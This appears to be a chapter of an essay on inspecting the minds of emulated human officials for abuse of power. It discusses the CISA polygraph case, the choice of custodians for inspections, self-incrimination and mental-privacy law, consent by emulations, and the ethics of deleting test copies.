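A recent American case suggests that when a senior official fails a test, the staff who arranged it may suffer first. In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sought access to a restricted intelligence programme that required a polygraph. Five members of Congress wrote in a letter (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026) that he had failed two tests, and that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had then suspended the clearances of at least six people involved in arranging them. The department told Fox News that he "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph test" and that staff had misled the agency's leaders by arranging an unsanctioned one.

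According to the lawmakers, a newly created internal unit investigated the staff, and nobody referred the matter to the inspectors general, the government's independent watchdogs. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026) reported that the department dropped the inquiry in March 2026 and cleared seven staff, some of whom had spent more than seven months on leave. Gottumukkala had moved to another post in the department in February.

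The failed test does not show that he was disloyal, since honest people fail too, as officials quoted in the press said. It also concerned his access to secrets, not his right to lead the agency. But the next person asked to arrange a test for a superior will know what happened to these seven. Fear of retaliation also weakens deterrence. If inspectors can enforce a failure only with probability *e*, an official benefits from abuse when the gain exceeds *e*(*s* − *f*)*L*, where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *L* the loss from failing. At the Council's suspicious threshold, an official whom inspectors could remove one time in four would accept any bribe worth more than 0.16*L*, against 0.64*L* if removal were certain.

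An emulated official's speed makes removal more urgent. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a living person. If such an official's suspension took effect an hour after she heard that she had failed the inspection, she would have about six weeks of her own time to destroy evidence, issue orders or make copies of herself. Suspension would have to take effect before she heard the result.

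An official's power could instead expire by default. Her orders would carry a digital signature that works for a limited period and can be renewed only by passing an inspection. If she failed or blocked an inspection, payment systems and weapons would stop accepting her orders once the signature expired, and no subordinate would have to confront her. However, inspectors could bring down a government by refusing to inspect it. A court could be allowed to extend a signature once, for a short time, if the delay was not the official's fault.

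Whoever operates the computers that run an official can also pause her, which is far easier than arresting a human ruler protected by guards. The operators must not take orders from her, but that independence would let them stop any government they disliked. The public also has to accept the inspection's result. One reader of Keller's essay doubted that a politician's supporters would change their minds after a lie detector exposed him, and expected them to find fault with the machine. Existing lie detectors make enough errors that this objection would often be reasonable.

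### Choosing a custodian

Each body that might run the inspections would be tempted to misuse them in its own way.

| Custodian | What it could abuse | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| The official's own department | Waive the test, tune the decoder, punish the staff who run it | Very little, since it answers to the person tested |
| A court | Learn the government's secrets while hearing cases against it, or protect the officials who appoint judges | Published reasons and appeals |
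| The legislature | Write questions that the opposition will fail, or leak readouts | Elections, and the prospect of becoming the minority |
| Rival officials | Invent failures, or trade one pass for another | Fear of the same treatment when their turn comes |

A legislature that must ask the executive for information depends on the executive to reply. A person familiar with the matter told ProPublica that the FBI had not answered a Senate committee's questions about polygraphs. Rival officials would look hardest for abuse, but Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics among emulations, and officials in the same coalition could easily agree to give each other passing results.

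Joint control reduces these dangers if the custodians are independent. Suppose each of five custodians has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of coming under improper control. If one of them ran inspections alone, the risk of a corrupt inspection would be 10 percent. If three of the five had to agree, it would be about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five to agree would make a corrupt inspection almost impossible, but there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one custodian was under improper control and could block every inspection. A majority rule is therefore the better choice for most decisions. Cryptographers can enforce it by splitting a key so that any three shares open an archive and any two reveal nothing.

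The 0.9 percent figure would be useless if one ruler appointed all five custodians, or if all five were copies of the same person. Dividing the work by function would still give some protection, because interference would leave a trace. The legislature could write the questions and the threshold into a public law that takes effect only after the next election, so no majority could be sure whom the law would catch. Rival parties could supply the inspectors who enter the safe, and a court could keep the register of copies and order suspensions. Neither the official nor anyone she appoints could grant a waiver.

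## Consent, self-incrimination and mental privacy

Inspecting a person's mind requires justification, even when the inspector is honest. The usual justification is that nobody is owed power. Candidates for high office already disclose their finances and let investigators question their friends and former employers. A candidate who finds an inspection too intrusive can decline it and keep every right she had before she applied. The people she would govern could not escape her rule as easily, and they would suffer if she turned out to be a tyrant who never died.

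People have a claim to a fair chance at office, even though this argument defeats any claim to office itself. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, gives citizens a right of access to public service on equal terms and forbids unreasonable restrictions on standing for election. An inspection that fails 16 percent of honest candidates would be hard to defend as a reasonable restriction, even if the idea has merit in principle.

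The comparison with financial disclosure is also weaker than it looks. A candidate can avoid an embarrassing entry on her bank statement by not buying the shares, but she cannot choose her thoughts in the same way. The Covenant lets governments restrict speech for reasons such as public order, but it allows no restriction on freedom of thought, even in an emergency. In 1993 the committee that monitors the treaty added that governments may not compel anyone to reveal their thoughts, and it listed exclusion from jobs or public office among the ways of coercing belief. A question about loyalty to the ruling party would therefore be unacceptable even if every candidate agreed to answer it. Asking whether an official took a bribe last year is different, because courts routinely ask witnesses about their acts.

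Intentions are the difficult case. Criminal law usually requires a step towards a crime or an agreement with others to commit it, whereas the reference version suspends an official for a plan she has told nobody about. Its defenders could reply that suspension is not a punishment, and that no sensible government would leave a general in command once it knew he had decided on a coup. But people form intentions and drop them, and a decoder might confuse a decision with an angry daydream. Legislators could also require an outward step, such as asking for a list of loyal officers. That would protect the daydreamer but miss a plotter who does nothing until the day of the coup. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the post would let her do before anyone could stop her.

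### What the law allows employers to ask

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, or to punish anyone who refuses. Workers cannot sign this protection away, except in a written settlement of a legal dispute. For most private jobs, Congress thus rejected the argument that testing is acceptable because applicants can decline. But it exempted every government employer. The Labor Department's rule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reprints in *Exclusion for public sector employers* (2025), applies the exemption to civilian and military agencies in all three branches. The Act would protect neither an emulated cabinet secretary nor a clerk in her department.

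The Act would be stricter with a company that employed an emulated director. It defines a polygraph as an instrument that records the heart, breathing and skin, which an emulation may not have. It defines a lie detector more broadly, as any similar device used to judge honesty, and a decoder would probably qualify. The exceptions for employers investigating a theft or hiring certain security guards cover only polygraphs. Read literally, the Act would stop the company from using a decoder even where it could use a polygraph.

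An official who fails an inspection may also face prosecution, which raises the question of the right not to testify against oneself. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal. A year later, in *Gardner v. Broderick*, the Court indicated that a city could dismiss an officer for refusing to answer narrow questions about his duties, as long as it did not make him give up that protection. By analogy, a government could make truthful answers a condition of keeping office but could not use them to convict the official. Under the reference version, investigators look for documents after a failed inspection, and a court would have to decide whether the readout had tainted what they found.

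It is unclear whether the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination covers brain recordings. American courts let police take a suspect's blood by force because blood is physical evidence, but they protect "testimonial" evidence, which conveys what a person thinks or knows. In 2013, Shen collected the views of 15 scholars or pairs of scholars. Ten thought the amendment would protect people from compelled brain reading, two thought it would not, and three were unsure. Shen sides with the majority because he thinks a recording becomes testimonial as soon as somebody uses it to infer a mental state.

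Nita Farahany distinguishes what a person says, aloud or silently, from what the brain has already stored. She argues that existing doctrine mostly protects the first, which worries her. The distinction would matter greatly for an emulated official. The right against self-incrimination might cover her answers to an inspector's questions but still let the inspector search an archive of everything she thought last year, much as he might read a diary.

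In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India considered three techniques that police were using on suspects and witnesses: the polygraph, questioning under a sedative such as sodium pentothal, and a test of the brain's electrical activity that looks for recognition of details of a crime. The court held that forcing any of them on a person violates the right against self-incrimination and is an unjustified intrusion into mental privacy. It applied the ban outside criminal investigations too, because the results could expose people to harm other than punishment.

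The court allowed voluntary tests if the person has a lawyer, a magistrate records her consent, and an independent agency records the test. Even then, a court may not admit the results, because the subject does not consciously control her responses, but it may admit evidence that the police later discover with the help of the results. The reference version treats a failed inspection in much the same way.

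A job condition would probably survive this ruling if it applied only to candidates, who can withdraw. An official already in post would have to submit or lose her position, which looks much more like the kind of harm the court had in mind. The court reaffirmed its position in *Amlesh Kumar v. The State of Bihar* (Karol, 2025), where a lower court had accepted a police plan to question all the accused under sedation. According to SCC Online, the Supreme Court set that order aside and added that an accused person has no absolute right to take such a test either. An official who wanted an inspection to clear her name, as Semrau did with his brain scans, might therefore have to persuade a judge first.

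Newer laws protect brain data specifically. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. The amendment's wording is broad enough to cover a government that inspects its own officials, but it leaves the conditions to ordinary legislation, so a legislature could try to authorize such inspections by law.

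UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using the technology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees. Regular inspection of officials would be similar to such monitoring, but the recommendation is not binding.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. These laws mainly regulate companies, and Colorado's and California's do not bind state agencies, so they would mostly not apply to a government inspector, though they might apply to a company that hosted the official's software. California defines neural data as information from measuring a consumer's nervous system, so a court would have to decide whether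 an emulation has a nervous system and whether it is a consumer.

Most of these rules apply whether or not the test works, which seems right because a bad decoder can still do harm. For example, an official could have her mind searched and then be suspended over a false reading. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that mental privacy may be at risk both when brain data really do support conclusions about the mind and when someone merely believes they do and makes decisions on that basis.

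### Consent from someone who runs on a computer

In 2013, Shen's advice about government mind reading was "Don't panic!", partly because a subject has to lie still in a tube as loud as a jackhammer and so would know she was being scanned. He accepted that a method that worked unnoticed would need a new analysis. Mecacci and Haselager's five criteria for judging brain-reading methods include how easily a method can be used without the subject's knowledge and how far it works against her will. An emulation is the worst case on both, because whoever runs the computer can copy an emulated official's state without her noticing, and refusing to speak would not protect her.

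An emulation may have no mental privacy to begin with, because the owner of the machine she runs on may be able to read her mind at any time. If so, she loses little by agreeing to an inspection and gains nothing by refusing, so her signature is almost no evidence of what she wants. For her consent to mean something, the law would first have to give her the privacy that a living candidate has by nature. It could make inspectors ask for access and require hardware that hides a running program from the machine's owner, which today's chips do imperfectly.

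An emulated official may need her job to stay alive. Suppose a ministry owns the computers that its minister runs on, and an official who leaves must find her own. If she cannot, refusing an inspection means being switched off, and her consent is no more valid than consent given at gunpoint. The argument that inspection is voluntary because a candidate may decline it holds only if refusing leaves her no worse off than if she had never applied. A government could ensure this by guaranteeing every emulation enough hardware to live on, funded from a budget that no minister controls. A former official would probably have to run more slowly than before, but she has no right to keep the extra speed, because it was part of the power of the office.

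Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, doubt that an emulation's consent could justify what its makers do to it. They imagine a company building an emulation, Emma, from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then testing, deceiving and altering her until it thinks her safe to sell. Nobody can ask her before she exists, and the process would shape whatever she later said. She could not give informed consent, because the tests depend on deceiving her. Her mind also changes so much that agreement at one stage proves little about the next. Bradley and Saad add that treatment that harms someone for other people's benefit calls for stronger evidence of consent, as when a person gives a kidney to a stranger.

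An emulated official would be better placed to consent than Emma, because she would be a copy of one adult who could read the terms before the scan, and she would remember signing them. But the person who signed may have expected to go on living in her own body, with nobody reading her thoughts. In that case, she agreed to something that would happen only to somebody else. Even if the copy counts as the same person, the signature may be decades old by the time she takes office. Medical researchers let volunteers withdraw at any time because earlier consent may no longer reflect what they want. An official could have a similar right, with the loss of her office as the only penalty. If a government made 100 officials from one scan, it would need consent from each of them.

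Copying also makes it possible to manufacture consent. Suppose an official would refuse an inspection nine times out of ten, depending on her mood and how the request is worded. The inspector could save her state, ask, and, if she refuses, restore her and ask again. Within 50 attempts there is a 99.5 percent chance that some version of her agrees, and that version will sincerely say she was asked only once. A faction could also make many copies of a candidate, give them different experiences and nominate only those who welcome inspection. Logging every request and treating one refusal as binding on all copies would address repeated asking. Selection before nomination is harder to detect, because every copy that reaches the inspector is willing.

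### Copies that exist only to be tested

Staged tests avoid inspecting the official's thoughts, but they harm the copies being tested. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma suffers, and a staged test of an official could involve several of them, including deception, confinement and destruction. They reject the defence that her makers destroy copies to protect the public, partly because the makers created the danger. That defence would be weaker still for a copy of an official, because the copy is confined to a sealed simulation and threatens nobody.

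Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 percent chance that an emulation has interests like a human being's is enough to require a justification. At that probability, deleting the thousand copies from a single staged test would destroy ten people's worth of interests on average. But a government could hardly claim to be that doubtful, because it has judged the official fit to exercise power over others, and each copy is as much a person as she is.

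In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies for small jobs and to regard the end of such a copy much as people regard an evening they won't remember. This is plausible for a copy that has lived for an hour, because only that hour is lost. It is much less plausible for a copy that spends several years governing in a simulated office to test whether power corrupts it, because its friendships and changes of mind would end with it.

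The official's general agreement to staged tests would make the deception milder than Emma's, because she would know that some offers are false and each copy would remember agreeing to this. But agreeing to occasional false bribes does not cover everything an inspector might stage. A copy who believes that someone has kidnapped her daughter suffers as the original would. A sensible limit would be to stage only what an inspector could decently do to a living volunteer.

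Saving the copies instead of deleting them doesn't solve the problem, according to Bradley and Saad, because it adds more people and someone still has to decide what finally happens to them. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, as Hanson supposes, then a thousand copies slowed to a thousandth of the official's speed would together cost about as much to run as she does. An official who ran a thousand times faster than a living person could have her copies retire at ordinary human speed. But each inspection would add another thousand copies, and after ten inspections the retired copies would cost about ten times as much to run as the official, not counting memory.

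Whether a copy is the same person as the official also affects what its conduct can prove. Suppose a copy accepts the money and the government suspends the original. If the copy is the same person, the government has tricked her into being a witness against herself. If the copy is someone else, the official can object that she is being suspended for another person's act, and the government has created and perhaps deleted a separate person to get evidence. The government could answer that the copy's conduct is only a forecast of hers, as a psychological test result might be. This is consistent, but it concedes that the official has not yet done anything.

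### What narrower designs would cost

The reference version limits inspections to abuse of power, and legislators could limit them further. Each design in the table exposes something different.

| Design | What inspectors can read | What others learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Everything she thinks at work | Whatever inspectors keep or leak | Only what the decoder cannot read |
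| Fixed questions, published beforehand | Her responses during one session | A verdict and the readouts behind it | Abuses nobody thought to ask about |
| Sealed inspection | Everything, but only inside the safe | One yes or no | Clues that a later decoder might find |
| Inspection only after an incident | Her responses about that incident | Findings on one case | Abuse that leaves no outward sign |

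Asking an official fixed questions intrudes on her privacy far less than recording her continuously. The American polygraph act requires a test to last at least 90 minutes, and one session of that length a year would expose about 1/6,000 of her time. The intrusion is greater than that fraction suggests, because a question can call up any of her memories. Still, she would know when the inspector was reading her mind and what he wanted to know.

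The sealed inspection reveals the least to the public and the state, but the inspector's copy still sees everything. Its privacy also depends on deleting two copies after each session, the official's and the inspector's. A panel of five inspectors would raise that to six. Anyone who thinks that deleting a copy is close to killing a person should prefer published questions, even though they reveal more.

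The U.S. Congress has written rules for polygraph tests that could be used for inspections after an incident. An employer who has lost property may request a test only from an employee who had access to it and whom he reasonably suspects, and he must first give her a signed statement of his reasons. She may see every question beforehand and stop the test at any time. The examiner may not ask about her religion, politics, sexual behaviour, union activities or views on race. The employer may not punish her for the result, or for refusing the test, without other evidence, which can include the evidence that prompted the test. Under this standard, an official could not be suspended for failing a routine inspection, because there would be no other evidence against her.

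Inspection only after an incident also exposes far fewer people. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 officials are abusers, and that outside evidence casts suspicion on 20 officials in a given year, ten of them guilty. At the suspicious threshold, inspecting those 20 would catch eight abusers and wrongly fail one or two honest officials, while inspecting everybody would catch 40 abusers and wrongly fail 152 honest officials. Routine inspection would therefore catch 32 more abusers, but it would mean inspecting 940 more honest people, about 29 for each extra abuser caught, and suspending about 150 of them. The rate of suspicion here is invented, and auditors with good records would strengthen the case for inspecting only after an incident.
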